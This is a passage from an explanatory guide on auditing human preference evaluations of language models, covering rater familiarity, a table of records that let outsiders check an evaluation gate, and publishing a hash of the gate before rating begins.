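Raters who return for several rounds may also recognise the model's habits. The team can replace a third of the panel each round and have new and returning raters judge some of the same prompts. If returning raters prefer the new model 62% of the time and new raters prefer it 54% of the time, the returning raters may have learned its style, although with small groups the gap could also be due to chance.

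### A record that others can check

An outsider should be able to recalculate the result and check whether the decision followed the gate, which requires more than a win rate and a sample size.

| What to record | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The gate, its date and any later changes | Whether the team chose its criteria before seeing the results |
| Identifiers for the checkpoint and baseline, generation settings and dates | Whether the models differed only in the training under test |
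| The prompts, where they came from and every earlier use of them | Overlap with training data, and wear |
| The rater form, and how the team recruited, trained and paid raters | Whether raters were independent and suited to the task |
| What raters, analysts and managers knew at each stage, and raters' guesses about the source | Whether the blind held |
| Planned and actual numbers of judgments, with reasons for each exclusion | Whether the team stopped or dropped data at a convenient moment |
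| Every verdict, linked to its output and an anonymous rater code | The win rate, its interval and the effect of the tie rule |
| Results on every criterion, for every checkpoint that raters judged | Whether the team reported only its best result |
| The decision, who made it and the reasons for overruling the gate, if anyone did | Whether the decision followed from the evidence |

*SlopBench* recommends dating and preserving each run, and repeating it if a provider changes the model behind its service. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to permanently publish the scores of all variants, including private ones. Inside a company, the equivalent is a log that records all human evaluations and can't be edited by the training team.

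When prompts have to stay private, either because they come from users or because the team wants to reuse them, the team can show them to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. To prove later that it wrote the gate before rating began, the team can publish a cryptographic hash of the file beforehand. The hash is a short code that doesn't reveal the file's contents and would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. When the team releases the gate, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.
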